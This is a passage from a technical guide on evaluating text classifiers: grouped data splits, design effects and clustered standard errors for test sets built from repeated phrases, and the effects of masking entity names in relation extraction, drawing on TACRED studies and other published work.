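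Counting the groups for each label before splitting shows which labels have too few to appear in every fold. A label with only two groups, for example, will be missing from at least one of three folds. Using fewer folds may help, but the better solution is to add more phrases with that label. The number needed depends on how precise the score has to be.

### Examples that contain two items

Some examples contain two items that both have to be new, such as the word pairs in hypernymy detection. A lexical split drops every pair with one word on each side, and the size of the loss is easy to predict. Suppose each word goes to training with probability p, independently of the others. Both words of a pair are in training with probability p² and in test with probability (1 − p)². In all other cases the pair is lost. The expected share of lost pairs is

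1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

| Share of words in training (p) | Pairs kept for training | Pairs kept for test | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2/3 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1% | 18% |

The loss is greatest when the words are divided equally, which discards half the data. It falls as p moves away from one half, but the test set shrinks even faster. Putting 80% of the words in training leaves a test set of 4% of the pairs, not the 20% one might expect. The number of pairs in each set depends on the square of its share of the words, so the shares must be proportional to the square roots of the desired set sizes. For four times as many training pairs as test pairs, training needs twice as many words, so p is 2/3, and 44% of the pairs are lost.

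The same calculation works for three sets. Shwartz and colleagues wanted about 70% of their remaining pairs for training, 25% for test and 5% for validation. The square roots of these shares are 0.84, 0.50 and 0.22, so the sets get 54%, 32% and 14% of the words in proportion. The share of pairs kept is then 0.54² + 0.32² + 0.14², or about 41%. They kept 28,295 of 70,679 pairs, or 40%, so the loss was about what a random division of the words would cause.

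A planned division can do better than a random one by putting words that often occur together on the same side. Lavertu and colleagues describe two methods from biochemistry, DataSAIL and Lo-Hi, that treat splitting as an optimisation problem. In Lo-Hi, the problem is to find the fewest items whose removal splits the rest into separate parts of similar size. If only one item in each pair needs to be new, grouping by that item avoids losing any pairs.

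### When most of the data ends up in one group

Joining the pairs would avoid the loss, but in many datasets it isn't possible. If (dog, animal) must stay with (dog, pet), and (dog, pet) with (cat, pet), the links soon connect most of the vocabulary. This happened in the database-migration study, where grouping by two properties put 96% of the pairs in one group.

A standard result about random networks shows how suddenly it can happen. If phrases have c links each on average and the links fall at random, there is no dominant group as long as c is below 1. Above 1, one group contains a share S of all the phrases, where S is the positive solution of

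S = 1 − e^(−cS)

| Average links per phrase (c) | Share of phrases in the largest group |
|---|---|
| below 1 | close to 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

Links in real text bunch together, which usually leaves more small groups than the formula predicts. But a slightly looser similarity threshold can merge hundreds of groups into one, so it helps to plot the size of the largest group against the threshold before choosing a threshold.

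The next step is to find which items create the most links. These are often greetings, legal notices or very common words. If an item doesn't help predict the label, the grouping program can ignore it. If the links come from near-duplicates, the next step is to raise the threshold and read some of the pairs that no longer count, to check whether they are really different.

If the large group remains, Lavertu and colleagues' method splits it with the Leiden algorithm, which divides a network into communities, sets of items with many links to each other and few to items outside. The program puts each community entirely in training or test, then deletes any training row that still has a link to a test row. Few links run between communities, so it should have few rows to delete. The method combines joining with deletion, and deletes rows only where joining fails.

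Lavertu and colleagues tested this on 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, with models that predict how well each one stops bacteria from growing. They linked peptides whose sequences were at least 50% identical and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Scores were lower than under either a random split or a split by clusters from MMseqs2, a standard tool for grouping proteins. Less leakage would lower scores, but the test set might also have been harder because its peptides were more unusual. The software accepts other distance measures, so it could be used on text, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work there.

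A cruder option is to put the large group in training and test on everything else. With the migration data, that would have left only 79 of 1,833 pairs for the test set, and those pairs are unusual because they have no connection to the large group. Grouping by only one of the two properties, as the researchers did, is generally better.

### The validation set needs groups too

Even when the test set is built carefully, a validation set drawn at random from the remaining data rewards memorisation during tuning. Levy and colleagues drew their validation word pairs from the training set in this way. To avoid the problem, Shwartz and colleagues gave the training, validation and test sets separate vocabularies.

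One of the settings they tuned was the dropout rate, the share of a model's inputs that the training program switches off at random to make memorising harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a low rate gives 95% accuracy on known words and 65% on new ones, while a high rate gives 88% and 75%:

| Validation set | Score at low dropout | Score at high dropout | Setting chosen | Test score on new words |
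|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares words with training | 95% | 88% | Low | 65% |
| Has its own words | 65% | 75% | High | 75% |

Both test scores are valid, because the test words are new in both cases. The leaky validation set led the researchers to choose the wrong model, which scores ten points lower on the test set than the right one. They would also see a drop from 95% on validation to 65% on test, and might blame the test set.

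The simplest way to get three sets is to split twice, using the same groups both times, first to separate the test set and then to take a validation set from the rest, as Lavertu and colleagues do. Avram and Ţurcaş divide their 392 works into 276 for training, 58 for validation and 58 for test. They also keep each work whole in the five-fold cross-validation they use to choose models.

Data used to decide when to stop training is also validation data. Bayizere set aside three phrase groups from the test split for this purpose, so that the final score would not include rows used to choose the model. That left 9 of the 15 test phrases and 17,942 of the 34,425 rows. With so few phrases, a separate validation set makes the test set much smaller, so grouped cross-validation within the training data may be a better choice.

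### Cutting, augmenting and checking

Long documents often need cutting into passages, and small datasets often get extra rows through paraphrase, translation or templates. Both steps should wait until after the split. If someone cuts a story into 40 passages first, a random split treats them as 40 separate examples. Cutting the story after the split keeps all its passages on the same side. With Bayizere's 165 phrases, the safest order is to divide the phrases and then generate rows for each side separately, which avoids having to trace each row back to its phrase later. Paraphrases still need checking against the other side, because a rewritten training sentence can come out almost identical to a test sentence.

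Then check the result, and make the program stop if a check fails, so that nobody can overlook the figure as happened with Bayizere's first corpus. These checks catch most mistakes:

1. Every original row is in exactly one set or on a list of deleted rows, and the totals add up.
2. No group identifier occurs in more than one set.
3. No training phrase occurs anywhere in the cleaned-up text of the test rows. Search the text itself, because the identifiers may contain the same errors as the step that assigned them.
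4. For each test row, find the most similar training row, and have someone read the closest pairs. Lavertu and colleagues use this nearest-neighbour similarity to compare the quality of splits.

The same checks are needed between training and validation, and between validation and test. If the split leaves some overlap on purpose, such as the documentation pages in the migration data, the expected amount should be recorded, and the process should stop if the actual amount is higher.

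A check can also fail without anyone noticing. One of Bayizere's scripts, which checked table layout, found no columns in a table it couldn't parse and counted that as a pass. Similarly, an overlap check can find zero overlap because a stray full stop kept its search from matching anything. One way to test for this is to copy a training row into the test set under a new identifier and run the program again. If the program doesn't stop, its earlier results of zero overlap are not evidence that the split is clean.

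## How many distinct phrases a test set needs

A test set with too few phrases can give a score far from a classifier's true accuracy, even with a clean group split. The 17,942 rows in Bayizere's Kinyarwanda evaluation set come from only nine sentences. Four are labeled CRITICAL, four URGENT and one ROUTINE.

If a classifier misclassifies one of the four CRITICAL sentences, it will probably misclassify most of the rows built on that sentence. Its recall on CRITICAL, the share of CRITICAL rows it labels correctly, then drops by about 25 percentage points. One of Bayizere's models had 100% recall on ROUTINE, which only means that it classified a single sentence correctly.

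### What the extra rows are worth

The intra-cluster correlation, r, measures how strongly the classifier's results on rows with the same phrase tend to be right or wrong together. It is the share of the total variation in correctness that comes from differences between phrases. At r = 0, results on two rows with the same phrase are no more alike than results on two rows with different phrases, and at r = 1, the classifier gets either all of a phrase's rows right or all of them wrong.

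Suppose a phrase has m rows, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and v is the variance of one row's score. The variance of the phrase's total score has m terms of v, one for each row, and m(m − 1) terms of rv, one for each ordered pair of different rows. Together they come to

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the rows were independent, the variance would be mv. The factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect, which Anglin takes from Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rows that would give an equally precise score. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles it.

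If the nine Kinyarwanda sentences had equal numbers of rows, m would be about 1,994. For a classifier that scores 85%, this gives:

| r | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17,942 | ±0.5 points |
| 0.1 | 200 | 90 | ±7 points |
| 0.5 | 997 | 18 | ±16 points |
| 1 | 1,994 | 9 | ±23 points |

These values of r are only illustrations, because Bayizere didn't estimate r. The last margin would put the top of the range above 100%, a sign that the usual formula is too crude for so few observations.

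The effective sample size is largest when clusters are equal, but Bayizere attributes 8,975 rows, or 50.02%, to one sentence. The largest class has only 8,962 rows, so at least one of these counts must be wrong. If one sentence has half the rows and the other eight share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 36 at r = 0.1, 7 at r = 0.5 and less than 4 at r = 1. The nine sentences form only five phrase groups, and a model may get sentences in the same group right or wrong together.

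Generating more rows from the same sentences would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of phrases divided by r, so nine equally common phrases at r = 0.1 can never provide more information than 90 independent rows. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) point out in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that a trial with a fixed number of clusters may be unable to detect a small difference, however many patients each cluster has.

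A labelling budget is therefore better spent on new phrases. Anglin gives an example with 400 texts, an accuracy of 90% and r = 0.1. The margin of error is 4.3 points with 10 texts from each of 40 people, but 9.3 points with 50 texts from each of eight people.

### Setting the number in advance

Bayizere calculated that a test set needs 710 items to show that a classifier's accuracy is above 82% if its true accuracy is 86%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to be above 82%, which requires a score of about 85% on the test. A classifier with a true accuracy of 86% will sometimes score lower than that by chance, but with 710 items it has at least an 80% chance of reaching the required score.

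The number needed depends heavily on the assumed true performance. To show that recall on CRITICAL is above 91%, Bayizere needs 1,535 CRITICAL items if true recall is 93%, 365 if it is 95%, and 145 if it is 97%.

All these figures treat the items as independent, so they are minimums. With m rows per phrase, 710 has to be multiplied by the design effect to get the number of rows. Dividing that by m gives the number of phrases:

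710 × [r + (1 − r)/m]

| Rows per phrase (m) | Phrases at r = 0.1 | Phrases at r = 0.5 | Phrases at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 710 | 710 | 710 |
| 5 | 199 | 426 | 710 |
| 50 | 84 | 363 | 710 |

Adding rows can reduce the number of phrases needed, but never below 710 × r. The protocol for a hospital trial, *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units*, uses the same rule to find its minimum number of clusters. An ordinary trial would need 139 people per group, so with r = 0.03 this trial needs at least five clusters per group (139 × 0.03 = 4.17).

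When r is unknown, the safe plan is 710 phrases with one row each. That is enough only if the phrases are independent, and two wordings of the same symptom may not be. Bayizere assumes a phrase takes two or three minutes to write, so 710 would take between 24 and 36 hours. The generator makes about 7,700 rows per second, so it is tempting to add rows instead.

Each label needs its own count of distinct phrases. Recall on CRITICAL depends only on the CRITICAL rows, so adding hundreds of ROUTINE phrases doesn't make the recall estimate more precise.

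### Measuring the uncertainty

The simplest safeguard is to report the number of distinct phrases next to the number of rows, both overall and for each label. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for language-model evaluations, where several questions often share a passage of text.

Miller also explains how to calculate a clustered standard error, which allows for the correlation without needing a value for r. For each phrase, subtract the overall average score from the score of every row and add up the differences. Square each phrase's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of rows, n. In symbols, where s is a row's score and s̄ the average,

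SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over phrases of (Σ over its rows of (s − s̄))² ]

Suppose a test set has ten phrases with ten rows each. The classifier gets every row right for eight phrases and half the rows right for the other two, so it scores 90%. Each of the eight has one more right answer than the average of nine, and each of the other two has four fewer. The squares of these differences add up to 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40, so the clustered standard error is √40 ÷ 100, or 6.3 percentage points. The usual formula, which treats the 100 rows as independent, gives 3.0 points.

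Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each mathematics question in ten languages. The last column below gives a rough estimate of r, calculated by squaring the ratio of the two errors to get the design effect and then solving for r as if the clusters were equal in size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual error | Clustered error | Ratio | Implied r |
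|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

A small pilot test can provide a similar estimate for planning a larger one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) covers this use of earlier results to plan the precision of language-model evaluations. The estimate should use the same measure as the final report, because r can differ between measures. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for a question about the median and about 621 for a question about the 95th percentile.

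Test sets made from templates can have large design effects too. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has 5,180 multiple-choice questions generated from 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment. Treating each rule as one observation made the confidence intervals 3.2 times as wide, which implies a design effect of about 10 and an r of about 0.2. The paper reports an r of 0.896 and an effective sample of about 130, but these values would make the intervals about six times as wide. The lower r seems more plausible, since models got all or none of a rule's questions right in only 7.3% of cases.

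Clustering also affects comparisons between models. De Silva and colleagues tested whether the gap between their top two models could be due to chance. Counting every question separately gave a p-value of 0.15, meaning two equally good models would show a gap at least that large 15% of the time. Comparing the models rule by rule gave 0.51. With repeated phrases, the equivalent is to calculate the difference between two classifiers' scores on each phrase and treat those differences as the data.

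### Resampling phrases instead of rows

Some measures, such as F1, have no simple formula for the standard error. The bootstrap estimates their uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the existing one. To do this by phrase:

1. Draw as many phrases as the test set has, at random and with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the rows of each phrase drawn, twice if it came up twice, and calculate the score.
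3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

A clinic needs to know how much the score would change with nine different sentences. Resampling rows only shows how much it would change with other greetings and closing lines around the same nine. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, resamples whole prompts 10,000 times for some of its intervals. It collected 20 responses to each prompt, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt (r) was 0.258 for its main outcome, so its 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

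Anglin's simulations show how badly intervals can fail when they ignore clustering. With 5 to 50 people, about 30 texts from each, a true score of 90% and r of about 0.1, a standard interval that treated the texts as independent contained the true score only about 65% of the time, instead of 95%. Resampling people was better but still fell below 90% with fewer than 20 of them. Two other methods got close to 95% with 20 people:

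- One puts the effective sample size into a standard formula and widens the interval further to allow for the small number of people.
- The other is a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws people and then draws texts from each person. Anglin also adds an invented person with one right and one wrong answer, so that a near-perfect score can't produce an interval that is far too narrow.

In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make a related objection to standard errors like Miller's. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, relies on the central limit theorem, which needs a large number of independent observations. They argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred observations, and found that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly. When data is clustered by phrase, the phrases are the independent observations, so the test set needs a large number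 of them. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates clustered errors for language-model evaluations, makes the arithmetic easier but can't make up for having too few phrases.

The ROUTINE sentence is the extreme case. The model got every row containing it right, so every resample that includes it gives a recall of 100%. The interval therefore has no width, which looks like certainty even though the result rests on one sentence. Bayizere's program avoids this by counting the distinct sentences first and reporting no score if there are too few, as it did for this evaluation set.

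### Repeating the group split

Repeating training and testing with new group splits shows how the score would change if different phrases had been available for training. Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap don't show this because they treat the trained classifier as fixed.

Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023), in *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, did this with 28 English expressions that can be idiomatic or literal, such as "hit the road". Their classifier had to decide whether the expression in each of 1,205 sentences was idiomatic or literal. They first hand-picked seven test expressions whose verbs occur in none of the other 21. Then they repeatedly drew seven test expressions at random and trained on the rest.

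Each score is an AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random idiomatic sentence above a random literal one, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier used word vectors from either GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, or BERT, which gives a word different vectors in different sentences.

| Vectors | Average AUC, fixed seven | Average AUC, random sevens |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.749 | 0.772 |
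| BERT | 0.841 | 0.852 |

Klubička and colleagues expected the fixed split to be harder, because a random one can put "make a face" in training and "make a scene" in the test set. That may explain the gap, but the fixed split is also just one of more than a million possible sets of seven, and those seven may happen to be difficult. The paper gives margins of about 0.002 for the averages over random splits. These margins get smaller as the number of runs grows, so they don't show how far apart the scores on two individual splits could be. A report needs to include the spread of the individual scores to show that.

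Repeated splits reuse the same phrases, so treating them as independent experiments is a mistake. For example, 1,000 splits of 28 expressions still contain only 28 expressions. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect on 2,047 datasets, which were tabular rather than text. The common method divides the standard deviation of the cross-validation scores by the square root of the number of folds. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time. Without the division, the intervals contained it about 87% of the time.

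Grouped cross-validation uses every phrase for testing once. Bayizere's corpus has 165 phrases, which at r = 0.5 would be equivalent to up to 330 independent rows, compared with 18 for the nine sentences. Even 330 is less than half of the 710 that Bayizere's accuracy target requires. Each training run took 70 to 115 minutes on two processor cores, so five folds would take about six to ten hours.

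## Masking the repeated phrase

Masking changes the examples themselves, unlike a group split. In the dataset of invented companies with coin-toss labels, replacing every company name with COMPANY lowers the lookup table's accuracy to about 50%, even under a random split, because all 2,000 sentences now share one entry.

Real names are harder to deal with because they often carry some evidence about the right label as well as giving the model something to memorise, and masking removes both. Masking also produces a classifier that never sees names, so its score doesn't estimate how well a classifier that does see them would perform.

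### The variants on one sentence

Suppose a classifier has to label the relation between the person and the company in "Maria Keller joined Norvane in 2019." The person is the subject of the relation and the company is its object.

| Variant | What the classifier reads | What it can still tell about the names |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | Maria Keller joined Norvane in 2019 | Everything |
| Unknown token | UNKNOWN joined UNKNOWN in 2019 | Only where they stood |
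| Grammatical role | SUBJECT joined OBJECT in 2019 | Which one the question is about |
| Entity type | PERSON joined ORGANIZATION in 2019 | What kind of thing each one is |
| Type and role | SUBJECT-PERSON joined OBJECT-ORGANIZATION in 2019 | Both of these |
| Random name of the same type | Tomas Lindqvist joined Harrow Mills in 2019 | The kind of thing, if the new name makes it clear |

The replacement can also be memorised. If a program changes Norvane to Harrow Mills in every row, the lookup table stores the new name instead, so the program has to draw a fresh name for each row. Numbered placeholders such as COMPANY_1 and COMPANY_2 help a reader keep track of several companies in one text, but the numbering has to restart in each row for the same reason. A type label can also be so specific that it gives the classifier the answer, as URGENT_SYMPTOM would if it replaced a patient's symptoms.

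Masking a name with one token per word reveals how many words it has, so *Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses a single token for each name.

### What masking did on TACRED

Most of the evidence on masking comes from relation extraction, the task of deciding how two entities in a sentence are related. The usual dataset is TACRED, which has 106,264 examples, each a sentence with a marked subject and object. The label is "no relation" for 79.5% of the examples and one of 41 relations, such as a person's employer or place of birth, for the rest. The training data comes from 2009 to 2012, the validation data from 2013 and the test data from 2014.

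Splitting by year still leaves many of the same entities in both the training and test sets. About 70% of TACRED's 15,509 test examples contain at least one entity that also occurs in the training data, and only 4,599 contain none. Some of the overlap comes from job titles and pronouns such as "she", which TACRED also counts as entities.

Alt, Hübner and Hennig compared four masks on the validation set in *Improving Relation Extraction by Pre-trained Language Representations* (2019). Their model started from an early GPT language model trained on about 7,000 books. Precision is the share of a model's predicted relations that are correct, and all scores are out of 100.

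| Mask | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 58.1 | 63.3 |
| Unknown token | 56.9 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
| Grammatical role | 63.8 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| Entity type | 68.8 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| Type and role | 68.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 |

On the test set, the model scored 67.4 with masked entities and 62.8 with the original ones. Alt and colleagues attribute the lower score to overfitting to particular names. That is probably part of the explanation, but masking with a type both hides the name and supplies a type label that the unmasked model never received. The role mask alone, which hides names without supplying types, lowers F1 from 63.3 to 56.1. Adding types to it raises F1 by 11.9 points.

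The benefit of masking also depends on pre-training. When Alt and colleagues trained the same network without the pre-trained language model, the type-and-role mask raised F1 from 43.3 to 64.2. With pre-training, the gain was 4.7 points.

### How much the names reveal without the sentence

Peng and colleagues separated the two sources of information by giving models only part of each TACRED example. They tested BERT, a pre-trained language model, and a convolutional neural network (CNN) without that pre-training.

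| What the model reads | F1, CNN | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the names | 54.7 | 68.3 |
| Sentence with types in place of the names | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| Sentence with roles in place of the names | 44.1 | 57.0 |
| The two names, without the sentence | 43.4 | 46.6 |
| The two types, without the sentence | 29.5 | 27.7 |

BERT scores 46.6 when given only the two names, even though it can't see what the sentence says about them. Given only their types, it scores 27.7. The other 19 points come from more specific information in the names. This could be labels memorised from the training set, facts BERT learned during pre-training, or finer type distinctions than TACRED makes, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

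BERT does about equally well whether the full sentence contains names or types, but it makes different mistakes. In one test sentence, a woman "was born in Washington state", and the model that saw names answered that she lived there. In the training data, "Washington" occurred only with the label for state of residence, so masking the name should prevent this kind of mistake.

The model given only entity types got the relation wrong for a boy whom one source called Ruben and another called Ruben van Assouw. The correct relation is "alternate names". The evidence for it is that one name contains the other, and replacing both names with PERSON removes that evidence.

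Peng and colleagues also examined a sample of the errors that BERT made only when it saw roles instead of names. In 31% of them, the masked sentence no longer gave a person enough information to identify the relation, and in another 27% it had become ambiguous. For example, a soldier "transferred to Camp Hope, Iraq" has moved to a country, but with "Iraq" hidden, the place could equally be a state or province. In the remaining 42%, the wording still expressed the relation clearly but the model missed it, which suggests that the unmasked model had relied on the names to get those examples right.

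The effect of masking varies by dataset. On ChemProt, which covers relations between chemicals and proteins, hiding the names lowers BERT's score by only 1.5 points, compared with 11.3 on TACRED. On SemEval 2010 Task 8, the entities are ordinary nouns, as in "The key was in a chest", where the word "chest" rightly suggests a container. Alt and colleagues' model scored 87.1 there with the nouns visible and 79.1 with unknown tokens in their place.

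### The case for keeping the names

Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, used a typed marker, which keeps the name and puts the type next to it, so the input looks something like "person: Maria Keller joined organization: Norvane in 2019". They compared this with the type-and-role mask on the full TACRED test set and on the 4,599 examples whose entities never occur in training.

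| Model | Full test, mask | Full test, names marked without types | Full test, names with types | New entities, mask | New entities, names with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.6 | 68.4 | 71.5 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| BERT-large | 70.6 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 60.9 | 71.4 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 78.7 |

Scores can be compared fairly within each test, but not between the test on new entities and the full test, because the mix of relations is different. For the two BERT models, masking scores higher than using names without types but lower than using names with types, so much of the apparent benefit of masking came from the type labels.

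The results on new entities are the strongest evidence against masking. A label memorised for a name in TACRED's training data can't help on a name that doesn't occur there, yet the models that were given names still did better, so names must carry information that transfers. A model can recognise "Iraq" as a country without a TACRED training example that contains it, and the words "University" or "Bank" in a name give the model more information than the mask ORGANIZATION does.

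The size of the advantage is less certain. The 0.6-point gap for BERT-base could easily be noise. On Re-TACRED, a version of the dataset with corrected labels, the gaps on new entities are more convincing, at 3.2 points for BERT-base and 4.2 for BERT-large. RoBERTa's 9.3-point gap on TACRED is probably inflated because the mask introduces new special tokens that the model has to learn from scratch, and RoBERTa handles such tokens badly. Even with the names visible, it scored 3.6 points lower when the typed markers were new tokens than when they were ordinary words and punctuation.

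These entities are new to TACRED's training data, but many of them may have appeared in the pre-training data of BERT and RoBERTa. That exposure is a real advantage in classifying news about well-known organisations, but it would help much less with a clinic's patients or companies founded last month.

### Swapping in other names

Another way to test a model's dependence on names is to change the names in the test set and leave the rest of each sentence alone. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of people and organisations in TACRED's test set with random names of the same type, from a list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations. They tested LUKE, a language model pre-trained with extra information about entities, and Zhou and Chen's RoBERTa model.

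| Model | F1, original names | F1, replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| LUKE, names visible | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| LUKE, type mask | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| Zhou and Chen's model, names visible | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| Zhou and Chen's model, type mask | 60.9 | 61.3 |

The masked models' scores barely change because masking hides the names. The small differences probably arise because Wang and colleagues dropped examples with faulty entity annotations, leaving 12,419 examples.

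The drops of 27.7 and 25.3 points are a worst case, because the program kept replacing the names in any example the model still got right, up to 200 times. Suppose a model gives the right answer for 99.5% of the names that could go into a sentence. If the draws are independent, its chance of being right on all 200 is 0.995^200, or about 37%. A spam filter might face such conditions, since a spammer can keep trying names until one works, but a news classifier normally processes each sentence with only one set of names.

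Some random names are also misleading in themselves. In one sentence about a loan agreement, the random names were the American Association of University Women and its Willingboro Chapter, and LUKE predicted "members".

Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) made a newer comparison in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, using TACRED, the financial dataset REFinD and the biomedical dataset BioRED. They replaced test entities with others from Wikipedia so that none overlapped with the training data. The scores below are for LUKE.

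| Treatment of names | TACRED, original | TACRED, replaced | REFinD, original | REFinD, replaced | BioRED, original | BioRED, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 71.1 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Type-and-role mask | 63.6 | 61.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 40.2 |
| Random substitution | 66.6 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 72.9 | 56.2 | 46.7 |
| Partly blurred | 70.4 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

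Without masking, LUKE's score on TACRED falls 7.3 points when names are replaced. This is far less than in Wang and colleagues' test, so the repeated attempts probably account for much of the larger drop there. Masking narrows the gap to 1.9 points, but mainly by lowering the score on the original names. The masked model scores lower than the unmasked one on both test sets in all three datasets. A smaller gap is therefore a poor reason to choose a model that also scores lower on new names.

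The BioRED result is odd because a model that can't see the names shouldn't lose 13 points when they change. The mask may have missed some mentions of the entities, or the test set with the changed names may differ in other ways.

The last row is Mensah and colleagues' own method, which mixes each name's vector half and half with a noisy version that keeps less information about the particular entity. It scores best on the replaced names in all three datasets. With RoBERTa instead of LUKE, it did about as well as an older method of the same kind, so the advantage over masking seems to come from keeping part of the name rather than from the details of this method.

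How the mask is built into the model also matters. Masked LUKE scores 63.6 on TACRED in Mensah and colleagues' experiments but only 44.9 in Wang and colleagues', so a poor result for one masked model is weak evidence against masking in general.

### When the hidden words are the evidence

Masking can also hurt language models that judge a text without any training on labelled examples. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate how likely a credit downgrade was from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. The calls and the later ratings came after the model's training data ended, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training. Its estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than its estimates from masked ones. When a statistical model included both sets, the estimates from masked transcripts added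 no significant predictive power.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs, which may signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but careful cost control at a profitable technology company. Masking the company and the number makes the two announcements identical. When the researchers restored one kind of masked item at a time, numbers and the names of companies and people recovered much more of the lost information than places did. They attribute about 41% of the loss to the model finding different evidence or none, and the other 59% to it judging the same passage differently.

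In *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties*, Model, Ahmadi and Vamvas (2026) found that masking names made almost no difference to the accuracy of a classifier that identifies which of six varieties of Romansh, a language of eastern Switzerland, a text is in. They trained it once on text with the names masked and once on the original text. Accuracy differed by 0.2 points or less on three of the four test sets and by 0.7 points on the other. Newspapers and broadcasters report the same regional events in several varieties, so names do little to distinguish the varieties, while short sequences of letters identify them well.

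Bayizere's Kinyarwanda messages are at the other extreme. If a mask hides the symptom phrase, neither a nurse nor a classifier can judge how urgent the message is, so only a group split can deal with the repetition.

A text may also contain the name of its label. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) trained classifiers to assign 64 labels, such as "Cochlear Implants", to patents for assistive technology. They added over 20,000 texts written by a language model to 165 real training patents. The model's instructions included the labels each text should have. A label's name appeared in 79–91% of the generated texts, compared with 50% of the real patents. A classifier might therefore have learned only to look for those names.

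To check, the researchers replaced all 64 label names and their common plurals with a placeholder in the training, validation and test text.

| Training data | F1, label names visible | F1, label names masked |
|---|---|---|
| 165 real patents | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Real patents and generated texts | 0.702 | 0.654 |
| Gain from the generated texts | 0.582 | 0.545 |

After masking, 94% of the gain remained, so the classifier wasn't relying mainly on the exact label names. It could still have used paraphrases such as "implant in the inner ear", which weren't masked. The test also doesn't show that the generated texts taught the classifier much about patents. Repeating the 165 real patents until there were as many training examples raised F1 to 0.678, so most of the gain came from having more training examples of any kind.

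In a second check, Yousefiramandi and Cooney removed the label names from the instructions and generated the texts again. The classifier in the table, BERT-for-Patents, kept 86% of its score. Another model, ModernBERT, fell from 0.622 to 0.029. Much of that fall came from a numerical fault in training rather than dependence on the label names, and more precise arithmetic raised the score to 0.417. A large drop after masking is therefore worth investigating before attributing it to memorisation.

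### Using the same mask at test time

If a classifier is trained on text masked with placeholders such as PERSON and ORGANIZATION and then tested on unmasked text, it has to handle names like "Maria Keller" and "Norvane" that weren't in its training data. Masking only the test text causes the same problem, because a classifier trained on real names has to handle unfamiliar placeholders. In either case, the score falls partly because the input has changed, whether or not the classifier memorised anything. Masking only the test text can be a useful diagnostic, but it doesn't measure how well a classifier trained on masked text works.

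The same program, with the same settings, should therefore mask the training, validation and test text, and also the text the classifier receives in use. If the program finds names automatically in use, it should also do so in the test. TACRED comes with entity types already marked, so a score based on these annotations may be too high for a system that has to find the types itself. Wang and colleagues also found wrong entity boundaries or types in more than 10% of the test examples, including one where "Bank of America", the owner of a company, was marked as a person. A type mask would replace the bank's name with PERSON.

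Random substitution causes fewer problems at test time. The model still trains on ordinary names, so in principle it can work on unmasked text, but Mensah and colleagues' results suggest it may do worse than a model trained on the original names.

### What a mask leaves behind

A program that searches for "Ruben van Assouw" will miss "Ruben", "van Assouw" and "the boy". It may also miss inflected forms, such as the Finnish *Helsingissä* ("in Helsinki"), which doesn't contain the string "Helsinki". Name-recognition software finds more of these forms but still misses some, especially if its users set a strict threshold. Model and colleagues masked a name only when their software gave it a score of at least 0.98, which avoids hiding ordinary words but leaves doubtful names visible.

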